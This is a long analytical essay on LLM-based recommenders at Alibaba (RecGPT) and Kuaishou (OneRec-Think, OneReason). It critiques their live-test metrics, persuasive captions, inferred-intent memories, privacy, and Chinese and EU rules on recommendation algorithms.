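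The extra orders under V2 may have been less likely to end in completed purchases. Alibaba distinguishes the value of completed purchases from gross sales value, which includes returned orders. In the feed, gross sales rose by 1.53% but completed purchases by only 0.34%. If 80 yuan of every 100 yuan of orders under V1 ended in completed purchases, then for every 100 yuan of V1 orders, V2 would have added 1.53 yuan of orders but only 0.27 yuan of completed purchases. In the grid, it would have added 3.39 yuan of orders and 1.69 yuan of completed purchases.

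We would expect this if V2 led people to order more things that they later cancelled or returned. But some orders may still have been incomplete when the test ended, and chance could explain part of the difference. Alibaba could clear this up by publishing return and cancellation rates for both groups. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives the number of completed purchases but not their value, so readers cannot repeat the comparison for V3.

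V3's largest gains were in gross sales value, which rose by about twice as much as the number of purchases. If the two measures cover the same purchases, the average purchase was about 2% more expensive in the feed and 4% in the grid. Lena might be spending more on better running shoes, or on blender features she doesn't need.

These tests are fairly good evidence that each complete system raised clicks compared with the one before it, but none isolates the effect of inferring intent. V1 also introduced short written explanations beside products, and V2 rewrote them, so some of the extra clicks may be due to the explanations. V3 changed the memory, the item codes, the form of reasoning, the reward and the retrieval model at once.

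### Two tests at Kuaishou

Kuaishou tested OneRec-Think for one week on 1.29% of traffic in its main video app, against its existing online model. Liu and colleagues report that people spent 0.159% more time in the app, or about ten seconds a day for someone who normally spends 100 minutes there. The researchers say that gains of 0.1% are considered substantial in industrial recommendation, and that further tests at other times also produced significant increases.

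Watch time rose by 0.169% and the number of videos viewed by 0.150%. Time per video rose by only about 0.02%, so almost all of the extra watch time came from people watching more videos.

People also forwarded 0.758% more videos, followed 0.431% more accounts and saved 0.098% more items. Likes rose by only 0.019%, so likes per video viewed fell by about 0.13%. The result is mixed by the standard of Milli, Belli and Hardt, who give an explicit like more weight than a click, because people liked a smaller share of the videos they watched but forwarded a larger share. Both changes are small, and without margins of error neither deserves much weight.

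The *OneReason Technical Report* describes a ten-day test in local-services advertising, with 5% of traffic in each group. The model supplied adverts directly in the slow route and guided OneRec with its predictions in the fast route. The test compared each route, and the two together, with the existing system.

| Arrangement | Impressions | Conversions | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneReason supplies adverts | +0.940% | +5.870% | +4.528% |
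| OneReason guides OneRec | +6.831% | +7.935% | +4.636% |
| Both | +10.332% | +12.643% | +8.234% |

When OneReason supplied adverts directly, revenue per impression rose by about 3.6%, which suggests that it matched people with adverts better. When it guided OneRec instead, revenue per impression fell by about 2%, but total revenue rose because the system showed more adverts. Using OneReason in both ways increased total revenue the most, again because the system showed more adverts.

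The click figures for the combined arrangement don't fit this account. Clicks rose by 1.709% and impressions by 10.332%, so the click-through rate should have fallen by about 8%, but Kuaishou reports that it rose by 0.519%. Kuaishou may have counted impressions differently for the two sets of figures. Until it explains the discrepancy, the revenue per impression is uncertain too.

Kuaishou also broke down the results of the direct arrangement by user activity. Revenue rose by 2.419% among the most active users, 4.815% among those in the middle, and 13.323% among the least active. The company attributes this pattern to OneReason's ability to infer interests from a profile and a few actions, while conventional models depend on a long history. That explanation is plausible, and the results are some of the better evidence that these models add information a click model lacks. But a percentage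 gain can look large when the starting revenue is small, and Kuaishou doesn't publish the starting amounts.

The result also has a less comfortable interpretation, since some infrequent users have decided to use the app less. If Lena had cut down on videos to get more sleep, she might still welcome an advert for a sports massage, but a system that was unusually good at drawing her back into buying things could be working against her deliberate choice, and revenue would rise in both cases.

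### How each measure would move

Suppose that Taobao became much better at serving Lena's reflective interests. Now suppose instead that it only became better at exploiting her impulses.

| Measure | Taobao serves her reflective interests | Taobao exploits her impulses |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Rise if she sees more things she needs, fall if she finds the right shoes at once | Rise |
| Dwell time | Rises if she enjoys comparing products, falls if choosing becomes easier | Rises |
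| Purchases | Rise if she lacks equipment, fall if she wants to spend less | Rise, perhaps followed by more returns |
| Novelty | Rises if she discovers something useful, falls if she mainly needs to restock | Rises if unfamiliar bargains tempt her |
| Diversity | Rises if Taobao recognizes more of her interests, falls if she wants to concentrate on the race | Rises if varied offers hold her attention, falls if one kind works best |
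| Retention | Rises if visits are useful, or falls if she needs fewer of them | Rises through habit, then falls if she gives up the app |

An increase in any of these measures is compatible with both cases, so the published results, which are nearly all increases, can't distinguish them. A fall can be ambiguous too. If Taobao showed Lena the right shoes on the first screen, she might click once and leave. A company that launched only versions that raised clicks and dwell time would reject a version that did this, although she would probably prefer it.

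Alibaba lists dwell time as a measure of user experience, and interprets V1's 4.82% increase as a sign that recommendations became more relevant and surprising and that users were more satisfied. Dwell time calls for particular caution here. The increase may well reflect satisfaction, but the two-system model described earlier predicts that temptation also lengthens sessions, and the test can't distinguish the two because it didn't measure satisfaction separately.

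Purchases are more informative because they tend to be more deliberate, and companies could learn even more from them by tracking them for longer. If a customer cancels an order the next morning, that is fairly good evidence that she regrets it, while buying the same shoes again when they wear out is good evidence that she didn't regret buying the first pair. A four-day test could catch the cancellation but not the second purchase.

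With V1, the diversity of the categories people clicked on rose by 6.96%, while the diversity of the categories it showed them rose by only 0.11%. Users therefore clicked more widely within almost the same range of categories as before. Alibaba cites the 6.96% rise when it says that V1 broke through "information bubbles".

One reason could be that V1 chose better products within each category. Lena may always have seen some camping equipment, but now she sees a head torch she could use on evening runs, and clicks on it. Another possible reason is that people clicked more, since people who click on more products tend to reach more categories. Visits to product pages rose by 9.47%, more than the diversity of clicks did. To distinguish between these explanations, Alibaba could compare users who made the same number of clicks, or count the categories in each person's first ten clicks.

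Alibaba also found that under V1, less popular products received a larger share of exposure and click-through rates became more even between popular and obscure products. This benefits smaller merchants if it lasts. It is weaker evidence of a benefit to Lena, because a blender from a small shop tempts her in much the same way as one from a famous brand.

For V2, novelty is the share of recommended products that the user hasn't interacted with before. It rose by 11.46% in the grid, the largest change in any of the Taobao tests. Novelty doesn't measure how people respond, and a system that picked products at random would score extremely well on it. The increase means more because click-through rate also rose, so users evidently found at least some of the new products interesting, though neither metric measures whether they were glad to have found them.

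Retention is often the best of these measures, because users who regret their visits can stop coming back. In the V2 test, 30-day retention in the feed rose by 0.05%. If 80% of users normally return, that means four more returning users in every 10,000. If each group had five million users, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in roughly one test in nine. The evidence would be stronger if the normal return rate were much higher than 80%, but Alibaba doesn't publish the rate or the number of users.

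It is also unclear how a two-week test measured 30-day retention. Alibaba may have kept tracking the groups after the test, or it may define the measure differently. If V1's users switched to V2 when the test ended, the groups would have received different treatment for only the first two weeks of the 30 days.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because retention can stay stable while visits become much less valuable to users. As in the two-system model, Lena's visits could lose most of their value before she stopped making them. V3's 0.56% rise in daily active users, which Alibaba treats as a sign of healthy retention, could also include visits that don't benefit users. If Lena opens Taobao on two extra nights because she is putting off sleep, she counts as an active user on both.

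### Alibaba's study of repetition

The *RecGPT Technical Report* includes a separate user experience study, in which Alibaba compared recommendations from V1 with those from the earlier system for 500 randomly selected active users. Three evaluators read each user's purchases, clicks and other interactions in order, along with what the system had previously shown. They then judged, from the user's point of view, whether the recommendation lists contained obvious repetition. Alibaba counted a judgement only if all three agreed.

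The first question is whether the person browsing the page sees any duplication. Those who answer yes then say where it comes from and whether the products are identical, similar in style, or part of the same series. The report describes the study as a survey of online users' feedback, and the questions are worded as if for them. But the method and results describe evaluators' judgements, and Alibaba publishes no separate answers from the 500 shoppers.

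The repetition rate fell from 37.1% to 36.2%. In the first four positions, where users look most, the clustering of similar products fell from 27.7% to 25.3%. Adverts seemed to hide some of the improvement in the repetition rate, which fell by 0.88 percentage points with adverts and 1.57 without them.

These are small differences for a study of this size. If the repetition rate is the share of lists that evaluators judged repetitive, and each group had 500 lists, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points either way. The margin would be smaller if the evaluators saw both systems' lists for the same user, or if the rate were a share of individual products rather than lists. Alibaba doesn't specify which of these applies.

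The larger difficulty is that whether a page is repetitive doesn't show whether the user would endorse it. Lena may want to see six similar pairs of running shoes so she can compare them before a race, and an evaluator could correctly call that page repetitive. The evaluator would find no repetition in a page with a blender, a foot spa, fairy lights and a travel pillow, even if she later regretted opening it.

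The evaluators knew a great deal about what each shopper had done, but they couldn't ask her why. Lena's history would show them that she often buys discounted kitchen goods, which is information the recommender also has, but not that she would like to stop. Alibaba's study plan mentions measures of both user satisfaction and repetition, but the published results include only repetition.

### Asking users about what an algorithm chose

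Research on social media offers a better model because it has compared what an engagement-based system chooses with what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the algorithm Twitter used to rank posts. At the time, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

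The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. They left out adverts.

Each participant then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order. The questions covered the emotions the author expressed, the emotions the tweet caused, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, participants also rated the tweet's political leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

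Earlier studies had found that emotional posts receive more engagement, but this could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Comparing the algorithm's list with a chronological one controlled for this. Both lists reflected the same choices about whom to follow, so any consistent difference between them came from the algorithm.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, based on how much the answers varied for the chronological list. Tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. The political tweets it selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets followed much the same pattern as the participants'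 ratings.

Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose. Yet Milli and colleagues point out that people in Twitter's own randomized experiments spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that the algorithm was giving people what they wanted. This is direct evidence that engagement can rise in a live test even when users report no corresponding preference in a survey.

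This result concerns political tweets, which differ greatly from products such as running shoes, so it doesn't show that optimizing for engagement is bad in general. The algorithm's selections also made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers hadn't expected happiness to rise with the others.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, but it may also have reinforced users' existing political views, because people tended to value tweets that agreed with them. This part of the study was exploratory. The researchers assembled the timeline afterwards from tweets they had already collected, and nobody used it in daily life, so it can't show how people would feel after a month with such a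 feed.

### What a similar test of RecGPT would need

A comparable study of RecGPT would collect two sets of recommendations for Lena at the same moment, before she had seen either. Choosing a baseline would be harder than on Twitter, because a shop's home page doesn't start from a list of accounts she chose to follow and so has no equivalent of the chronological timeline. Alibaba's previous system would be a poor substitute, because too many other things have changed since.

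The most useful baseline would be RecGPT without the inferred intent. Alibaba could keep the same product catalogue, retrieval model and ranker, but give the language model a list of recent purchases instead of a persona. A second baseline could use the persona of another shopper of the same age and sex with a history of similar length. If shoppers didn't prefer the products recommended from their own personas to those recommended from someone else's, inferring their intent would be improving their recommendations very little.

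She would then rate the products in random order, without captions or countdown clocks, and without knowing where each came from. A single question about whether she likes a product wouldn't be enough. The study would need to ask separately:

- whether the inferred interest is true of her
- whether she wants Taobao to use it when choosing what to show
- whether she wants to see products like this one when she opens the app

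A shopper might agree that "looks for bargains late at night" describes her accurately and still prefer that the shop ignore it. She might also be happy for the shop to use the marathon to recommend shoes, but not six kinds of energy gel. A study would need to ask about both the profile and the products to detect both problems.

Researchers would also record how likely Lena was to click each product, using the ranker's prediction and her later behaviour in the app. They could then look for products that she was likely to click but rated poorly in her answers. The number of these products in each list matters more than the average rating, because a system could raise the average by adding several pairs of excellent shoes while also adding a countdown offer that she finds very hard to resist.

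The timing of the questions would need as much care as their wording. Lena's answers at midnight may change by morning, so the study should ask her some of the questions again the next day. A month later, it could ask which purchases she was still glad of and which recommendations she wished she hadn't seen. Asking repeatedly would tell researchers more about her reflective interests than a single survey can. They would still have to account for her forgetting most of what she scrolled past and wanting to defend her purchases.

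A study like this wouldn't need a huge sample. Milli and colleagues could detect an effect as small as 0.08 standard deviations with 806 participants. Access to the recommender is the more serious obstacle. Their browser extension could read Twitter's web page without the company's help, but only Alibaba can run RecGPT on the same shopper with and without her persona.

Ratings of a single screen would also miss effects that build up over time. To measure those, Alibaba would have to assign people at random to the different versions for several months, and survey a small sample from each group at regular intervals. It could also track return visits. Milli and colleagues mention work by Agarwal and colleagues on a recommender that uses the timing of people's returns to estimate whether it meets their deeper preferences. Alibaba could test the assumption that returns reflect those preferences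 by checking whether the shoppers who came back most often were the ones who said they were glad they had.

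## What users can see, correct and be influenced by

A study can ask users whether an inferred interest is accurate only if someone shows it to them. RecGPT-V3 already stores these interests in ordinary language, so Alibaba could display them and let users correct them. Alibaba could also use the same text to write product captions that are more persuasive to each user.

### What the memory contains

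The examples in the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* show how personal a memory can be. Some memory units track a baby's age in months or record a first pet. Another notes that a K-pop fan has been buying everything from album pre-orders to concert goods since March 2023. In a longer example, the system infers from a shopper's history, including searches for a line of rackets, that the person is a serious badminton player with an attacking style.

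The user attributes that accompany a history can reveal even more. A sample profile in the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* describes a 28-year-old woman in Beijing who is a Gemini and was born in the year of the Ox. Her age and the two signs together narrow her date of birth to about a month.

Taobao could have worked out the baby's age from the nappies it sold the parents, without a language model. But a written memory makes this knowledge much easier to use, because anyone with access can read in a minute what would otherwise take a search through tens of thousands of records.

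The memory is also wrong fairly often. The annotators' figure of 82.89% means that about one behaviour pattern in six was wrong. Suppose a user has five memory units, as in one of Alibaba's examples, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all five are correct is then

0.8289⁵ ≈ 39%

Mistakes probably cluster in confusing histories, so more users than this may have a memory with no errors. But the annotators checked only the first version of each memory, and Alibaba gives no accuracy figure for updated memories.

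Some mistakes hardly matter. If the system records a badminton player's interest as tennis, the player will see a few useless rackets. An inference about infant care can matter more, even if it was right when the system made it. A family that has lost a baby will stop buying baby products, but the stored inference will stay the same because only new behaviour changes it. The shopping record doesn't show the loss, but the family could tell the system about it in a few seconds.

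Alibaba's report on the memory describes no way for shoppers to view, correct or delete a unit, though Taobao's app may have settings that the report leaves out. Each unit already links to representative records behind it, which is much of what a page for viewing and editing units would need. On such a page, Lena could open "Home Cooking", see the purchases that led to it, and remove the ones she made for her sister.

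### Captions that explain and captions that sell

Shoppers see one kind of text from RecGPT, the short captions beside products. Alibaba's *RecGPT Technical Report* introduces them as an answer to "why is this product recommended to me".

Writing a new caption for every shopper and product would take too long, so V1 prepares captions in advance. It uses item tags to link each interest to product categories, then pairs the interest with products in those categories. A language model writes a caption for each pair from the interest, the date and the product's details. When the recommender chooses a product for Lena, the system searches these prepared captions for one that fits both the product and one of her interests.

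The table contains no record of why the product reached Lena's screen. Suppose the ranker puts a blender near the top because it predicts she will tap on one at midnight. The lookup finds cooking among her interests and adds a line about smoothies. Lena could reasonably conclude that Taobao chose the blender because she cooks. If a product has no sensible connection to the user's interests, the prompt instructs the model to write about the product's own qualities.

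Alibaba's quality standards don't test whether a caption gives the real reason for a recommendation. V1's captions had to be relevant, factual, clear and safe, but "factual" refers to the product. In one set of examples, the user likes outdoor travel and the product is a backpack. Alibaba accepts a caption that presents the backpack as a companion for mountains and rivers, and rejects one about carrying office documents because it ignores the user's interest. By this standard, it would reject the office caption even if the system had recommended the backpack because it was popular with office workers. Alibaba also rejects a caption that names the user and urges her to buy quickly, which it describes as a privacy leak and a hard sell. Human reviewers passed 95.8% of the trained model's captions.

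V2 added three criteria: timeliness, informativeness and attractiveness, which includes a caption's emotional appeal and "persuasive power". Under the longer list, 40.73% of V2's captions met all the criteria, compared with 36.03% of V1's. That is a relative improvement of 13%, but Alibaba reports 77.6% in its introduction without explaining the difference. In another table, Alibaba labels the same two figures a "superior rate", although its definition of "superior" allows a caption to excel on most criteria instead of all. Because a caption could fail for being dull, a low score doesn't mean that most captions were misleading.

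V2 first chooses a caption style to suit the user, product and occasion, then writes the caption in that style. For a children's toy, it might choose a playful line in a gentle tone to create an emotional connection with parents. The caption it produced was "Spins like a blue butterfly in the air." This is good advertising copy, but it doesn't tell parents why Taobao picked the toy.

Reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency. A caption's main reward is for meeting human standards, but as with tags, it earns nothing below a minimum diversity score. For captions, Alibaba calculates diversity as

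*R*(div) = (1 / *L*) × Σ log[160 / (*n*ᵢ + 1)]

where *L* is the number of tokens in the caption and *n*ᵢ is how many of the last 160 captions contain token *i*. With natural logarithms, a token that appears in none of them adds about 5.1 to the sum, while one that appears in 79 adds only 0.7. The condition stops thousands of captions from sounding alike. But honest reasons tend to repeat. "You bought running gear in April" might be the true reason for a dozen recommendations, and a model that kept giving it could fail the diversity condition and earn nothing.

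An explanation of a recommendation has to change when the reasons for it change, whereas a promotion only has to suit the product and the audience. An explanation for the blender might read, "People who browse late at night often tap on this, and you bought baking tins in March." Lena could act on this, for example by asking Taobao to ignore her late-night taps. If she sees only the promotional line about smoothies, she may delete cooking from her profile and not understand why Taobao still recommends blenders.

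A shop can reasonably promote its products, and an informative caption can help a buyer, but promotion shouldn't be presented as an explanation of why an item was recommended. Putting the promotion and the explanation on separate lines would solve much of the problem, though the explanation would need retrieval and ranking data that the caption model doesn't receive.

### The intention economy

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (Harvard Data Science Review, 30 December 2024), Chaudhary and Penn argue that language models could create a market in people's intentions. Persuasive captions raise a milder form of the same concern.

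Chaudhary says in the University of Cambridge article that what people say to an assistant, and how they say it, allows far more intimate inferences than records of their online behaviour. In this account, a model can use these inferences to forecast what somebody is likely to want, and a company can offer the forecast to advertisers through automated bidding, perhaps before the person has made up her mind. The assistant can then steer the conversation towards the sale, using what it has learned about her vocabulary, her politics and how much flattery she likes. In one example, an assistant recalls that a user felt overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket they had talked about.

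The final step goes beyond ordinary targeting, in which a shoe company buys Lena's attention by paying to appear in front of her. When the company buys her intention, it pays to influence a decision she is still forming. The abstract, quoted in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, applies the argument to choices ranging from hotels to political candidates. If such influence worked well, it would also weaken the case for asking people what they want on reflection, because the system might already have partly shaped their answers.

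The evidence that companies are moving this way is mostly their own statements and tools. In 2023, OpenAI asked for data that expresses human intention. A product director at the e-commerce company Shopify described chatbots that would get the user's intent explicitly. Apple's App Intents framework, which connects apps to its assistant Siri, lets developers suggest actions a person may take next. These examples are good evidence that companies want to infer intent, but none involves selling it.

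Alibaba's RecGPT forms lasting descriptions of what people want, ranks products partly by expected revenue, and writes captions to suit each person. It works from shopping records rather than intimate conversations, and Alibaba doesn't describe auctioning the inferred intents to sellers.

In reply, Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) expresses some doubt that an intention economy would differ from the attention economy we already have. Search advertising supports this doubt. When Lena types "marathon shoes", she reveals an intention, and shops have bid on searches like hers for many years. But she chose to type those words, whereas she has no such choice when a system infers her intention, and she may not know it has done so.

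A different reply starts from the older meaning of "intention economy", in which customers state what they want and sellers respond. ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026) considers an AI agent that enters a market for a buyer with a clear instruction that specifies an item, a budget and some constraints. Lena's agent might ask for wide-fitting marathon shoes under 800 yuan, delivered by the end of the month. ProjectVRM argues that such an agent undermines digital marketing, which assumes that people's intentions are vague and open to manipulation.

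This would protect Lena well once she knows what she needs, but it would help less when she opens the app at midnight without any particular purpose. If Taobao supplied the agent, her instruction would also give the company her budget and deadline, which it could use to set a countdown.

The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* extends the concern about influence from what people want to what they think of asking. An assistant that follows how a person's questions develop could learn to predict the next one, and its owner could profit from shaping it. The essay's scenario of companies trading in people's emerging uncertainties is speculative, but Taobao already predicts users' next questions.

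### Inferring intent on the phone

*RecGPT-Mobile* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that runs inside the Taobao app and predicts the user's next search. The app stores recent behaviour on the phone. When Lena takes certain actions that suggest strong intent, the app assembles a prompt, and the model uses it to write a query she hasn't typed, such as "blister-proof running socks". A retrieval module searches with this query and sends products back to the phone.

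To save battery and computing time, the model runs only when her behaviour has changed enough. The app sorts recent actions by tags such as category or brand and calculates

drift = 0.4 × Δ*H* + 0.3 × (1 − *J*) + 0.3 × *D*

Δ*H* is the change in how widely her attention is spread, *J* is the overlap between the old and new sets of tags, and *D* measures how far the proportions have shifted. A new query requires a drift above 0.8.

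Taken literally, the formula with these published settings can fail to update the query after a complete change of interest. Suppose Lena's recent actions were half running shoes, a quarter socks and a quarter energy gels, and are now half prams, a quarter nappies and a quarter baby clothes. Because nothing overlaps, 1 − *J* is 1, and *D* can't exceed 1. But her attention is exactly as spread out as before, so Δ*H* is 0 and the drift is at most 0.6, which is too low to trigger an update. The formula would update the query if she moved from looking only at running shoes to browsing four categories equally, because Δ*H* would then be large.

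Running the model on the phone could improve privacy because the detailed prompt can stay there. Taobao wouldn't need to send every recent action to a server to infer an intent, so it could collect less data, provided it doesn't upload the same actions for other purposes.

The inferred query, however, presumably goes to Taobao's servers, because the retrieval module has to search a catalogue far too large for a phone. That query may be the most revealing data in the process, since the company learns more from "newborn nappies" than from a dozen separate taps. If the server stores it, Lena's record could contain a search she never made.

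Taobao also keeps central logs of purchases and searches, which supplied 60% of the examples used to train the phone's model. Data on products bought together supplied another 20%. Zhang and colleagues present the design mainly as a way to reduce delays and server costs, and they report no test of privacy. In a month-long test on four pages, including the cart and the order list, clicks rose by an average of 1.8% and payments by 2.7%.

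A more private version could request products from many categories at once and choose among them on the phone, so that the request wouldn't reveal to the server which category Lena was interested in. This would use more data and might miss the best products. A simpler improvement would be to display the predicted query with a button to change it. The query is short enough to read at a glance, and Lena could correct it before anything left the phone.

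### What an edit would have to change

RecGPT-V3 would tend to undo a user's edits to a stored profile, because its updates create new units from behaviour that fits no existing one. Suppose Lena deletes the "Home Cooking" unit and then taps on three blenders. Those taps would have updated the deleted unit, but now they match nothing, so the system may create it again. For the deletion to last, the system would have to record that she doesn't want this interest inferred, and every update would have to follow that record.

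The edit would also have to apply to the experts, the other retrieval channels and the ranker, because they all use her clicks. Otherwise, blenders could keep appearing after cooking had disappeared from the profile. Applying her restrictions again after ranking would be more reliable. She could then exclude kitchen gadgets between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., regardless of what the earlier stages predicted.

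Users' corrections can also be used to persuade them. If Lena writes "I'm trying to stop buying gadgets at night", she tells Taobao both what she wants on reflection and what tempts her. An expert rewarded for click scores might learn to respond by recommending one expensive gadget as a replacement for five cheap ones. Taobao could guard against this by using her edits only to limit recommendations, and not for writing captions or advertising.

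Some companies already offer a version of this control. In December 2025, Instagram introduced Your Algorithm for its short videos, which shows people topics it associates with them and lets them ask for more or less of each. The launch demonstrates that a large platform can display inferred interests in plain words, but not whether people use such a control after the first week or like their recommendations better as a result.

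People may make only modest use of controls over their inferred profiles, partly because they often have no settled view of what they want from a feed, as Barua, Wang and Zhang argued. Lena may never open a settings page, but she might answer a single question beside a product, such as "Are you still training for a race?", because judging a specific guess takes less effort than describing herself from scratch. But she could also easily accept a flattering guess that isn't quite true, so the number of people who confirm a profile would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

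### Rights over tags and profiles

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, come close to requiring an editable profile. Under Article 17, providers must offer either recommendations that don't target a person's characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the user tags about their personal characteristics that the service uses for recommendations.

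User tags in this sense describe people, unlike RecGPT's item tags, which describe products. The nearest equivalent in V3 is the label on a memory unit, such as "Infant Care" or "Pet Parenting", and it seems natural to treat that label as a user tag. It is less clear whether deleting the "Infant Care" label would also require removing the written summary beneath it, or the information about babies in the vectors used for retrieval. The article gives users a way to choose and delete tags, but doesn't mention rewriting a summary that is partly wrong.

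Article 8 of the same rules forbids algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive consumption. This ban addresses the midnight flash sale more directly than any right to edit does. Enforcing it would require a way to distinguish excessive consumption from ordinary shopping, and sales figures alone aren't enough for that.

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the service where the ordering happens.

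The article calls for a general description of the system, so a platform could comply by disclosing that it uses purchases, searches and predicted clicks, without telling Lena it has inferred that she has a baby. The article doesn't give her a right to edit that inference, though EU data protection law separately gives people rights to see their personal data and have inaccuracies corrected.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. EU law counts automated predictions of a person's interests and behaviour as profiling, so both a written persona and a click model's vectors would qualify.

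These European rules don't cover Taobao's Chinese home page, but the EU has designated AliExpress, Alibaba's international shop, as a very large platform. If AliExpress used a system like RecGPT, it would have to offer an alternative that doesn't infer intent. A shopper like Lena who chose that alternative would stop the shop from using her midnight taps to choose blenders, but she would also stop it from using her marathon to choose shoes.
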